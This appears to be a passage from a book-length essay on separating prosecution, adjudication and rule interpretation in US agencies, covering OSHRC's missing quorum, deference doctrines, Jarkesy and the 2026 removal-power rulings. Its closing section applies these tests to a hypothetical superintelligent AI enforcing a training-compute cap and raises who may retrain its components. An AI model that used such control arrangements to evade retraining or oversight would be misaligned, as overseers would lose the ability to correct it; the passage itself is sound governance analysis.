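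Suppose an OSHA inspector finds a cutting machine without a guard. OSHA issues a citation, which proposes a penalty and sets a date for fixing the machine. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026) describes the next steps. The employer has 15 working days to contest the citation, and employees can object that the date is too late. The Secretary of Labor forwards the file to the commission, which assigns it to one of its own administrative law judges. The judge's decision becomes final unless one of the three commissioners orders the full commission to review it. The losing side can then go to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

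The Secretary also decides whether there is a case. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1985 that the commission cannot review the Secretary's decision to withdraw a citation, so a worker who thinks the citation should stand cannot challenge the withdrawal there.

Few employers appear at a hearing. In the year to September 2025, OSHA completed 30,283 inspections and the commission's judges received 1,615 new cases. The judges disposed of 1,753 cases, only 23 of them after a hearing. An employer can presumably settle on better terms when it could take the case to an independent judge, but these figures don't measure how much better.

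George Robert Johnson's *The Split-Enforcement Model* (1987) compared the workplace safety system with a similar one for mines. The Administrative Conference drew on this research but took no position on whether the split was better than a combined agency. That was sensible, because comparing how often OSHA wins before the commission with how often the FTC wins before itself would have the same selection problems as the SEC's win rates.

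### The commission without a quorum

The commission's record on delay is much clearer. Two commissioners must agree before it can decide anything. According to OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, it had only one member for 40 per cent of the preceding five years and none after April 2025, so it could not decide cases for nearly half of that period.

| Year to September | Cases sent for review | Cases resolved | Average age of pending cases |
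|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 12 | 12 months |
| 2023 | 16 | 17 | 12 months |
| 2024 | 12 | 0 | 16 months |
| 2025 | 2 | 1 (a settlement) | 26 months |

In March 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025) warned that nearly three dozen cases faced indefinite postponement. Jonathan Snare joined the commission that November, and the president soon made him chairman (OSHRC, 2025). But Snare could not decide cases alone, and in April 2026 an industry group, the Workplace EHS Coalition, was still asking Congress in its *OHS Ecosystem Letter* (2026) to press for a working quorum. OSHRC's *Commissioners' Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on May 31, 2026* (2026) lists 36 waiting cases. The oldest, involving a paper box company, reached the commissioners in October 2021.

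Under the rules, one commissioner can send a case for review, but it takes two to decide it. A commission with only one member is therefore worse in one respect than an empty one, because it can take up cases and leave them undecided. In the year to September 2024, the lone member took up 12 cases that she had no power to decide. If nobody had taken them up, the judges' decisions would have become final.

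Workers may suffer much of the harm from delays. While a case is pending, the company need not pay the fine or make the safety changes, according to Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025), so an employer who expects to lose has good reason to want a long wait. Meanwhile, OSHA kept inspecting and issuing citations. An agency that both brings and decides cases can lose its quorum too, but its commissioners then generally cannot approve new complaints either, so new cases do not add to the backlog.

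The mine-safety system's review commission has the same weakness. Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (May 2026) reported that the administration had dismissed one of the commission's members, which would leave it without a quorum when two other members' terms expired in August.

### Two readings of a respirator rule

Delay was easy to see, but lawyers took longer to notice that nobody had said which of the two agencies should interpret an unclear safety standard. *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991) settled the question. The case began at the CF&I Steel Corporation, where coke ovens gave off carcinogenic emissions. An OSHA officer found that 28 employees had respirators too loose to pass a fit test, and proposed a $10,000 penalty.

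The officer cited a standard that required the company to "institute a respiratory protection program". The Secretary took this to include making sure the respirators fitted. The review commission read the standard as requiring only that the company train employees to use their respirators. It pointed out that another standard expressly required a proper fit, which would be pointless if the Secretary was right. The officer had acknowledged that he might have cited the wrong standard. The commission cancelled the citation, even though the loose respirators had exposed some workers to more fumes than the law allowed.

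The court of appeals thought both readings were reasonable, so it had to choose which agency to follow. It chose the commission, reasoning that an agency with the power to judge also has the power to declare what the law means. The system was by then two decades old, and other appeals courts had already split on the question, three siding with the Secretary and three with the commission.

Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that judges should follow the Secretary's reading if it is reasonable. He conceded that the Act did not address the point, so he inferred an answer from its structure. He reasoned that the Secretary had written the standards and so was better placed to know their purpose. The Secretary also saw every kind of workplace problem, while the commission saw only the small share that employers contested. And if the commission could make policy by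 interpreting standards, two agencies would be responsible for the programme, which the Senate committee had wanted to avoid.

CF&I objected that this defeated the purpose of the split. Congress had created the commission because employers feared a biased prosecutor, and now the prosecutor could decide mid-prosecution what the rule meant. Marshall thought the concern important but overstated. The commission would still find the facts and, like a court reviewing an agency, could reject a reading that was unreasonable or did not fit the rule's words. He also allowed that an employer might have a defence if the Secretary first announced a new reading in a citation, because the employer would have had no fair warning.

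Marshall's reply is convincing about disputed facts, but less so about disputed rules. Everyone agreed about the respirators at CF&I, and the case depended entirely on what one sentence required. A commission that has to accept any reasonable reading by the prosecutor has little left to judge in such a case. His argument about accountability is better, because a standard that OSHA's inspectors and the commission read differently would leave employers unsure what to buy and workers unsure what to demand.

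The commission accepted its smaller role but kept some power to interpret rules. *General Motors Corporation*, a 1995 commission decision reproduced by OSHA, concerns a rule on machines that might start unexpectedly during repairs. The commission acknowledged that it must follow the Secretary's reasonable reading of an unclear rule. But it found that the word "unexpected" was clear, and that the rule does not cover a machine that gives workers enough warning before it starts. A court of appeals agreed. In 2016 OSHA proposed deleting the word, then dropped the idea. Under this kind of deference, the judge still makes one important decision, which is whether the rule is unclear.

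### *Kisor* and *Loper Bright*

The U.S. Supreme Court has since made that decision matter more. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) concerned James Kisor, a Marine who served in Vietnam. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused him benefits for post-traumatic stress in 1983 and granted them in 2006. His eligibility for back payments depended on whether old service records were "relevant" under the department's own regulation. An appeals court found the word ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. Kisor asked the justices to end this kind of deference altogether.

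Five justices declined, but Justice Kagan's opinion attached conditions. A judge must first use every ordinary method of interpretation and still find the regulation genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must be reasonable, and it must be the agency's official position on a matter within its expertise. It must also reflect fair and considered judgment, which excludes a reading that the agency adopted to win a lawsuit or that surprises people. Kisor still lost when the case went back, because the appeals court decided that the word was clear and supported the department's reading.

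Justice Gorsuch would have abolished deference to an agency's reading of its own rules, because it lets one party to a case say what the law means. Critics also argue that the deference gives agencies a reason to write vague rules. Kagan replied that there was no real evidence of agencies doing so. Agencies also have a reason to write clearly, because they want people to comply without a lawsuit. But Gorsuch's objection does not depend on how agencies write their rules, and it is especially strong where a legislature has deliberately set up a separate judge.

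The Secretary might well lose the respirator case under these conditions. A judge who read the two standards together could conclude, as the commission did, that one covered training and the other fit. Even if the standards were still ambiguous, the Secretary's reading would be hard to call considered judgment, because the officer who first relied on it had doubts about his choice of standard.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned the interpretation of statutes rather than agencies' own regulations. Federal law let the government put observers on fishing boats to monitor the catch, and the fisheries agency required Atlantic herring boats to pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute did not specify whether the agency could make these boats pay. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading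 of an unclear statute. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires reviewing courts to decide all relevant questions of law. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that many unclear statutes raise policy questions that agencies understand better than judges do.

Agencies still have some influence in court. Courts largely accept their findings of fact, and a judge may find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive, especially if the agency has held it for a long time. Where Congress expressly leaves a choice to an agency, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" terms, the judge checks only that the agency stays within the grant and reasons properly. *Kisor* still governs how courts treat an agency's reading of its own regulations. The factory inspector's reading of her own guard standard could therefore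 carry weight, but she would have to persuade the judge of her reading of the statute that lets her write standards.

The two lines of cases are hard to reconcile. Marshall's decision in *Martin* rested on a presumption that Congress wants agencies to fill gaps by interpretation, and Roberts rejected that presumption for statutes. The D.C. Circuit (1989) had applied similar reasoning to the mine-safety statute itself, deferring to the Secretary's reading rather than the mine commission's in a miner's dispute about transfers. A court facing a new question about that statute today should defer to neither. *Martin* remains in force for safety standards, so who has the final say now depends on whether the unclear words are in the statute or in a rule made under it. Employers might find that distinction hard to understand, particularly when the rule repeats the statute's words.

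### *SEC v. Jarkesy* and the right to a jury

In the same month as *Loper Bright*, the U.S. Supreme Court moved some cases away from agencies' judges. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, who ran two hedge funds, of misleading investors. It tried him before its own judge and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held 6–3 that he had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trial in "Suits at common law".

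The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) sets out the Court's reasoning. The remedy mattered most. Courts of law, which used juries, ordered fines as punishment, whereas courts of equity, which did not use juries, ordered remedies that restored the previous state of affairs. Securities fraud was also closely related to the common-law claim of fraud. An exception exists for "public rights", such as immigration or tax collection, but the Court declined to extend it to this case.

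Workplace safety fines still seem not to require a jury. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court let the review commission impose them without one. *Jarkesy* distinguished that case instead of overruling it, because detailed safety standards had no counterpart in the common law. The origin of a duty thus helps determine who may judge its breach. This is a test of content, but none of the purposes of separation would suggest it. A fine of 50,000 dollars does the same damage to a company whether its duty comes from the law of fraud or from a technical standard, and a prosecutor who also judges is as likely to be biased in either case. The result may also change if the inspector fines an owner for carelessness in general instead of for breaching a specific standard, since the owner could then argue that this is the old claim of negligence under another name.

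In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that *Jarkesy* threatened more than 200 statutes. Courts have applied the decision unevenly since. In July 2025 the Third Circuit extended it to the Labor Department, which had ordered a New Jersey farm to pay penalties and back wages over its treatment of seasonal foreign workers. The judges thought the claim was essentially for breach of contract and so belonged in a court. On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government in two more cases that drew on *Jarkesy*. In one, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026), the SEC had demanded $4.1 million from a penny-stock trader. The Court held that making a wrongdoer give up illegal profits is an equitable remedy, available even if no victim can prove a loss.

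### Fines that nobody has to pay

The other case concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). AT&T and Verizon had sold their customers' location data, through intermediaries, to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. One of those companies let police officers locate phones if they uploaded a warrant or similar document, and a Missouri sheriff reportedly gained access by uploading irrelevant papers. The FCC found that the carriers had failed to protect the data and imposed penalties of about $57 million on AT&T and $47 million on Verizon. Both paid under protest and appealed. In 2025 one appeals court threw out AT&T's penalty because the agency had "levied punishment" before any jury was involved, while two others upheld the penalties against Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint.

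In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), eight US Supreme Court justices upheld the procedure on the ground that the carriers had never been obliged to pay. Roberts pointed out that the FCC cannot seize a company's assets to collect a penalty. It also cannot charge interest or hold an unpaid order against the company in later proceedings. If the company does nothing, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then hears the case as if the FCC had found no facts. The SEC, by contrast, could have collected its penalty from Jarkesy's wages.

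Australia's High Court had made a very similar distinction in *Brandy v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (1995). The commission's decisions on discrimination complaints became enforceable once someone registered them with a court, and the judges held that this gave judicial power to a body that was not a court. Both countries now let an agency reach a conclusion about a breach if a court properly examines the case before anyone has to comply.

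Justice Thomas agreed with this account of the law but not with its application to the two carriers. The FCC's orders had stated in bold capitals that each company was liable and told it to pay within thirty days. Several courts had refused to let defendants contest the agency's view of the law in a collection suit, and no carrier had ever had a jury trial in one. Thomas thought it unfair to tell the companies they should have known that the orders they obeyed were optional. He seems right about that, though the majority left open whether the carriers could seek a refund some other way.

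Under the decision, future cases will involve a more thorough separation of functions than Congress probably realized it was creating. The FCC investigates and accuses, the Justice Department decides whether to sue, a jury decides the facts, and the judge can consider the law afresh. HWG LLP's *Client Alert Update* (2026) advises companies that they should be able to challenge the agency's reading of the statute and its rules, as well as its account of the facts. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) stresses that the Court relied partly on an explicit statutory right to a jury, which many other agencies' statutes lack. The Congressional Research Service reports that at least eleven other statutes have similar procedures, including one on hydropower.

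A court assembles a new jury for each trial, so a jury cannot lack a quorum. The bottleneck is instead the Justice Department, which has limited staff and other priorities and may decline to sue even when the FCC is sure of its case. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators expect the extra work to be small, and suggests that Congress could let agencies bring their own suits. Companies are also at a disadvantage if the department never sues, because the FCC's finding stays on the public record and they cannot get a jury to contradict it. Roberts compared this to an indictment that a prosecutor later drops. The comparison is fair with respect to the right to a jury, but an indictment does not usually come with a long reasoned opinion that the defendant is guilty.

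### Settling a doubtful rule

These systems assign the last word on an unclear rule in different ways, even where they separate the other tasks alike.

| System | Who accuses | Who decides a contested case | Who settles an unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian awards after 1956 | Mostly employers and unions | Industrial Court | The same court, though the commission can amend the award |
| US workplace safety | Secretary of Labor | Review commission | The Secretary, if the reading is reasonable and meets the conditions in *Kisor* |
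| SEC penalties for fraud | SEC | Jury | Federal judge |
| FCC fines that a company refuses to pay | FCC, then the Justice Department | Jury | Federal judge |

Suppose the legislature has split the factory inspector's work as the House wanted in 1970. A board writes a standard requiring an "adequate" guard on every cutting machine, the inspector cites an owner whose guard is plastic, and a tribunal hears the case. If the inspector settles what "adequate" means, she can change the standard by prosecuting people. If the tribunal settles it, its members will make safety policy from the few cases that reach them. The board knows what it meant, or can decide now, but if it answers during the case, it will be making a rule for one known owner.

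Responsibility is just as hard to assign. If the plastic guard breaks and injures someone while the case is pending, the board can truthfully say that it required an adequate guard, the inspector that she issued a citation, and the tribunal that it had not yet reached the case. The best argument for leaving all the powers with a single inspector is that she would have nobody else to blame.

A legislature could reduce the problem by separating the fine from the repair. The tribunal would excuse the owner from the fine if the standard had not given fair warning that plastic was inadequate, but could still order a metal guard if the evidence showed that the machine was dangerous. The board would then have to publish a clarification that applies to everyone from a later date, much as the Australian commission can amend an award after a court has interpreted it. This would let a few careless owners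 escape a fine, and the tribunal would still have to judge what is dangerous. The legislature would also need a rule for when no tribunal is available, such as letting the first judge's decision take effect if nobody completes a review within six months. American employers and workers have had no such deadline, and some have waited more than four years.

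## Deciding who controls the holders of each task

The American workplace safety commission stopped working because nobody filled its empty seats. A government can also empty seats on purpose. Suppose a legislature has set up a board to write machine standards, an inspector to look for breaches and a tribunal to hear the cases, and a minister can dismiss anyone in these bodies without giving a reason. The minister then controls all three, even though the law assigns each task to a separate body. If the minister's brother owns a workshop, the minister can protect him by dismissing an inspector who cites him, which will discourage the next inspector from doing the same. If a tribunal member rules against the brother, the minister can dismiss that member and appoint a friendlier one, or leave the seat empty so that the tribunal lacks a quorum.

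A ban on dismissal would cause other problems, because an inspector may take bribes, the board may go years without publishing a standard, and voters who want safer factories need somebody they can hold responsible. The legislature therefore has to decide who may dismiss each official and for what reasons. For much of the past century, American judges tried to answer that question by classifying the official's function. The Supreme Court abandoned most of that approach in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the FTC.

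### A postmaster and a trade commissioner

The US Constitution lets the President appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent, but impeachment is the only way of removing them that it mentions. An 1876 statute required the President to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his pay.

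Chief Justice Taft, a former President, rejected the claim in *Myers v. United States* (1926). He reasoned that because a President cannot execute the laws alone, he must be able to choose the people who act for him and remove those for whom he can no longer be responsible. Taft relied heavily on the First Congress, which in 1789, after a long debate, set up the first departments under statutes written on the assumption that the President could dismiss their heads.

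Taft also considered executive officials who decide cases. He accepted that a President should not dictate the result of a particular case, but thought the President could dismiss the official afterwards because of the decision. This gives the parties very little protection, because an official who expects to be dismissed for a decision the President dislikes has almost as much reason to please him as one who has received an order.

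Nine years later the Court reached a different result for the FTC. William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman with connections to the timber industry, joined the commission in 1925 and called it "an instrument of oppression". President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal and dismissed Humphrey in a one-line letter. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the lost pay.

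In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously ruled for the executor. Justice George Sutherland confined *Myers* to "purely executive officers" and argued that the FTC's work was of another kind. He considered the commission an aid to the judiciary when it advised courts on remedies in antitrust cases, and an aid to the legislature when it wrote reports for Congress. He called its work of charging companies with unfair competition and deciding those charges partly "quasi-legislative" and partly "quasi-judicial", meaning that it resembled legislating and judging. He also made the practical argument that nobody can rely on an official to stay independent of a person who may dismiss him at any time.

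The practical reason is sound and does not depend on how the tasks are labeled. The classification is much weaker, because accusing a company of breaking the law is neither legislating nor judging. Sutherland even allowed that an official might perform an executive function without exercising executive power, but he hardly explained the distinction.

Courts at first applied the decision broadly to boards with several members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Sutherland's approach worked best in *Wiener v. United States* (1958), which concerned a commission that only decided compensation claims from people the enemy had imprisoned or interned in the Second World War. The statute did not mention dismissal, but the justices unanimously held that the President could not remove a commissioner just to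 install someone he preferred. A body with one task is easy to classify by function, but the FTC had several, so a judge had to choose which of them defined the commission.

### A prosecutor whom the President could not dismiss

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. The Attorney General and his deputy resigned rather than carry out the order, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. Congress later created the independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed by judges to investigate senior officials. By the 1980s the law allowed the Attorney General to dismiss the counsel only for good cause or incapacity.

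This arrangement should have failed Sutherland's test, because few jobs are more plainly executive than prosecuting crimes. But the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Chief Justice William Rehnquist conceded that people would now regard the FTC's 1935 powers as executive, at least to some degree. He thought the Court should ask whether the limit on dismissal prevented the President from doing his constitutional job, rather than rely on "rigid categories". The official's functions still mattered to that question. An independent counsel had a narrow, temporary assignment and did not make general policy.

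Rehnquist's approach suited the case, since the reason for protecting the counsel was that a President has a personal interest in investigations of his own staff. It was less clear about how much interference with the President would be too much. Members of both parties came to think that the protection gave independent counsels too much freedom and too little reason to stop investigating, and Congress let the law expire in 1999.

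The Court then began to narrow the protection without returning to Sutherland's categories. In 2010 it rejected an arrangement in which only officials with protected jobs could dismiss other officials with protected jobs. In 2020 it held that a President could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Multi-member commissions like the FTC kept their protection for another six years.

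### The majority in *Slaughter*

President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and dismissed her and the other Democratic commissioner in March 2025. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any wrongdoing. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the choice of a single President over an executive council. Alexander Hamilton had defended that choice in *The Federalist* by warning that having several people at the top tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Roberts inferred that officials who use the President's power must answer to him, which requires that he be able to dismiss them at will. Voters can then hold the President responsible for what those officials do.

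He went on to classify the FTC's main activities, all of them as executive:

- writing rules, because the commission fills out vague statutory phrases such as "unfair or deceptive" acts by making discretionary choices;
- deciding cases in-house, because it can issue final decisions and put companies under orders, on pain of penalties, before any court has heard the case;
- suing in federal court, because whoever enforces the law has to choose which violators to pursue and what remedy to seek. In 2025 one such suit produced a judgment of 2.5 billion dollars against Amazon.

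The argument is strongest for the lawsuits, because voters might reasonably want to blame a President for the choice of whom to sue. It is weakest for the in-house cases, which Roberts covers in a few lines. He shows that the commission's orders are powerful, but so are a court's. He does not discuss whether a company contesting a charge should have judges whom the President can dismiss.

Roberts rejected Sutherland's vocabulary. An agency that carries out a statute against private parties exercises executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He quoted a 1952 dissent in which Justice Robert Jackson called "quasi" a "smooth cover which we draw over our confusion". But in the same sentence Jackson said that using "quasi" amounted to a confession that all the recognised classifications had broken down. If they had, "executive" is as unreliable as "quasi-judicial", and Roberts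 needed a classification that worked. He also quoted Peter Strauss's complaint that only "blind feats of definition" could turn prosecution into something other than executive work, but Strauss had concluded that nobody should try to assign each agency to a single branch.

The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, but left several questions open:

- It did not define the outer limits of executive power.
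- It did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court.
- It suggested that bodies which only investigate and inform might count as aids to Congress, and so might fall outside the President's control.
- It set the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, aside as a possible special case.

The suggestion about investigation could matter a great deal when a legislature divides an enforcer's work. The legislature might be able to protect an inspector who only reports what she finds, but not one who can also fine people or take them to court.

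The question about tribunals affects the workplace safety commission, because its statute also limits dismissal to inefficiency, neglect and malfeasance. The President can already dismiss the Secretary of Labor, who prosecutes employers. If he can also dismiss the commissioners at will, he will have power over both sides of the split that Congress made in 1970.

### Gorsuch's warning

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority opinion in full, but his concurrence describes the agencies in terms that are hard to reconcile with it. He wrote that Congress has given agencies "vast legislative and judicial powers" in addition to the job of executing statutes, and that a President who can dismiss their leaders effectively controls those powers too. Agencies can still decide disputes in-house, he wrote, but now under the President's control.

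He worried most about the combination. A company that has displeased the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but the FTC might then outlaw one of its business practices, and the securities regulator might create a new offence that covers its conduct. Such a campaign would have been hard to organise when different people led these agencies and could refuse to cooperate. Presidents can also exert control by having White House staff review proposed regulations and by moving civil servants into categories that are easier to dismiss. In 2026 the government moved tens of thousands of positions into such categories.

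Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given the agencies so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them. He admitted the evidence was mixed, since Congress has also granted broad powers to departments whose heads Presidents could always dismiss. But Congress would have to overcome a veto to take back the agencies' powers, as he had warned in the tariff case. He therefore wanted the courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine and send more disputes to judges and juries.

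His account of the danger is more convincing than his remedy. Judges would have to identify legislative power to return it to Congress, and the nondelegation cases show that they seldom agree about where it begins. In the meantime, the President has the agencies' powers. It is riskier for the Court to remove the agencies' independence first and reduce their authority later, if ever, than it would have been to do the reverse.

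### The dissent on function, practice and independence

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, defended the idea behind *Humphrey's Executor* more than its wording. She argued that some government work calls for impartial judgment, and that Congress may give the people who do it some independence from the President. She noted that courts had used the term "quasi-judicial" since the early nineteenth century for specialist officials whose work resembled a judge's. She also denied that the FTC had fundamentally changed since 1935, when it could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions. In her view, if Congress had since added powers that a protected commission should not hold, the Court could have struck down those powers and kept the removal protection.

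The idea of matching an official's tenure to his function may go back to 1789. Madison told the House that the work of the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled public accounts, was partly judicial, and that there might be strong reasons for him not to serve at the President's pleasure. Roberts pointed out that Madison then proposed a fixed term that the President could cut short. Madison's remark strongly suggests that he saw the problem, but it is only weak evidence that he thought Congress could solve it by banning dismissal.

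Roberts and Sotomayor also disagreed about what the First Congress had decided. Roberts thought it had recognised that the Constitution gives the President the power to dismiss, so no statute can reduce it. Sotomayor thought the House had settled only that the Senate's consent was unnecessary, and had never voted on whether a statute could limit the grounds for dismissal. The final bill supports her narrower reading, at least on its face, because it only provided for the custody of the department's papers whenever the President removed its head.

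The dissent has the better evidence on later practice. Congress protected the members of a railway commission from dismissal at will in 1887, and then those of a customs board in 1890, the Federal Reserve Board in 1913 and the FTC in 1914. It later did the same for dozens of other bodies. More than a dozen Presidents accepted this, and few objected. Roberts answered that long practice had not saved the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* either. Sotomayor replied that the Court in *Chadha* was enforcing explicit rules about how Congress passes a bill, whereas no clause of the Constitution gives the President an unlimited power of dismissal.

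Sotomayor listed the President's other means of influence, such as choosing the FTC's chair and shaping its budget, and observed that the commission's priorities had plainly shifted from one administration to the next. She meant this as reassurance that the President was never powerless, but it also suggests that protected commissioners were less independent than Congress had hoped. Roberts made a related point by quoting a 2001 article by Justice Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, which argued that insulating an agency from the President tends to give Congress more influence over it. A limit on dismissal may therefore change which politicians influence an official without making the official independent of politics.

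Sotomayor's most practical argument was that the other safeguards depend on limiting the President's power to dismiss commissioners. The FTC's statute allows no more than three of the five commissioners to belong to the same party, and staggers their seven-year terms so that no President can replace them all at once. A President who can dismiss commissioners at will can get around both rules by removing his opponents and leaving their seats empty. By June 2026 the FTC had only two commissioners.

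### The exception for the central bank

On the same day, in another opinion by Roberts, the Supreme Court refused in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to let the President remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while her lawsuit continued. The vote was five to four, and only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

Federal Reserve governors serve for fourteen years unless the President removes them "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused Governor Lisa Cook of having described two homes as her principal residence, before she joined the Board, to get cheaper mortgages. The President posted on social media that she "must resign, now!!!" and dismissed her five days later. Chief Justice Roberts held that the statute entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that the post did not meet that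 standard.

Roberts also rejected the government's view that almost any concern about a governor's conduct could count as cause. The reason must be substantial enough to suggest that the governor is unfit for the job, and must not be a pretext for finding a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise any past misstep would give the President an excuse to remove a governor, and governors would vote with this in mind. Sutherland applied the same reasoning about fear of dismissal to the FTC in the 1935 decision that Roberts had just overruled.

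The protection is limited because the Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and the President may try to remove her again with a proper procedure. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that future Presidents could still dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully.

Roberts justified the exception with history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Private shareholders chose the First Bank's directors and twenty of the Second Bank's twenty-five directors. In his view, the founders had learned that even a suspicion of political control could ruin a currency, and the Federal Reserve continued their practice in a more complex economy.

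Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, accused the majority of endorsing "a contradiction", because if all executive power belongs to the President, the Board cannot exercise some of it independently. Thomas argued that the early banks offered no precedent, because they were businesses that regulated nobody. The Board, by contrast, writes binding rules for banks, can fine them up to a million dollars a day for some reporting violations, and bans individuals from working in the industry. Sotomayor, in her *Slaughter* dissent, also found the exception hard to justify, but she saw no reason to protect only monetary policy if some work should be free of political interference.

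Their criticism is hard to answer on Roberts's own terms. In *Slaughter* he treated writing rules and imposing penalties as executive wherever they occur, and the Board does both. He could have confined the exception to votes on interest rates, but he protected the governors in all their existing work. He added only that Congress might not be free to give them new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The exception therefore depends more on the institution and its history than on any function.

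A better defence is that a President facing an election gains from cheap credit now, while the inflation may arrive after the vote. That is a good reason to deny him control over interest rates, but it applies at least as strongly to control over officials who enforce campaign finance law against his opponents. Kavanaugh's blunter reason was that doubt about the central bank's independence could cause turmoil in the world economy. He may well be right, but this shows only that the exception is useful.

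### When one party holds several branches

Even perfect protection against dismissal would not make officials check one another if they were all on the same side, as in Montesquieu's Venice. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, applies a similar idea to the United States. Madison had expected the ambitions of people in each branch to counteract those of people in the others. Levinson and Pildes argue that politicians have little reason to defend a branch for its own sake. They want to win elections and enact policies, and their party helps them do both. Congress therefore tends to resist a President of the other party and to cooperate with one of its own, although the Constitution gives it the same powers either way.

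Political scientists have found some support for this. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), studied major American laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when different parties controlled the two branches. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found that Presidents began major military operations less often when the opposing party was strong in Congress.

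David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991), however, found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress held prominent investigations of the executive about as often when one party controlled both branches as when control was divided. American parties were looser coalitions for much of that period, so the result may not hold for today's more unified parties. Some later research has found more investigations under divided government. Even a large majority from the president's own party may resist him. In 1937 the heavily Democratic Senate blocked Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court.

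The theory also explains Congress better than it explains the courts. Judges who serve for life depend much less on their party, and President Trump had appointed two of the justices who ruled against his tariffs in 2026. A constitution also cannot apply the theory directly, because voters decide whether one party wins both Congress and the presidency. Divided government, when voters choose it, may produce obstruction as easily as useful scrutiny.

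A legislature can still give the opposition a secure place inside the government. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the federal parliament can force it to open an inquiry even if the governing majority objects. The FTC's limit on how many commissioners could belong to one party served a similar purpose, since commissioners from the minority party could see the agency's files and publish dissents. That safeguard required no theory of which acts are quasi-judicial, but it worked only if commissioners were protected from dismissal, and *Slaughter* removed that protection.

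The legislature that set up the factory bodies could decide separately who controls each one. It might let the minister dismiss the inspector freely, so that voters have someone to blame for lax inspection, provided that the inspector cannot impose fines. Members of the tribunal would be harder to remove. They might serve fixed terms, stay until a successor arrives, and lose their posts only if a court found serious misconduct after a hearing. The opposition could nominate some of them. The minister could still cut the tribunal's budget, so the legislature would have to set the budget itself. It would also need to identify less obvious kinds of control, such as a single developer's ability to retrain every component of an AI enforcer.

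## Applying the tests to a superintelligent enforcer

A designer has to decide what each component of an AI enforcer does before anyone can settle who may retrain it. Suppose a group of governments gives a superintelligent AI a single mandate to stop any AI training run above 10²⁶ operations. In a training run, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total number of operations gives a rough idea of how capable the finished model will be.

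Lawmakers already use such thresholds, though not to ban anything. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest AI developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Nobody has built the enforcer, so any conclusion about it drawn from courts and agencies is an inference. Some of these inferences depend only on how rules and evidence work, and should apply to machines fairly well. Others depend on human motives, such as a commissioner's reluctance to admit a mistake, and are much less certain.

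### Six acts under one mandate

The mandate is like a speed limit, which is about as clear as rules get. But to carry it out, the enforcer has to do at least six things: meter data centres, estimate the size of each run, decide what counts as one run, order a halt, cut the power and eventually revise the threshold.

Metering might mean reading each data centre's electricity use and the activity of its chips. This changes nobody's rights and sets no standard, so tests of content don't classify it, just as they don't classify other kinds of investigation.

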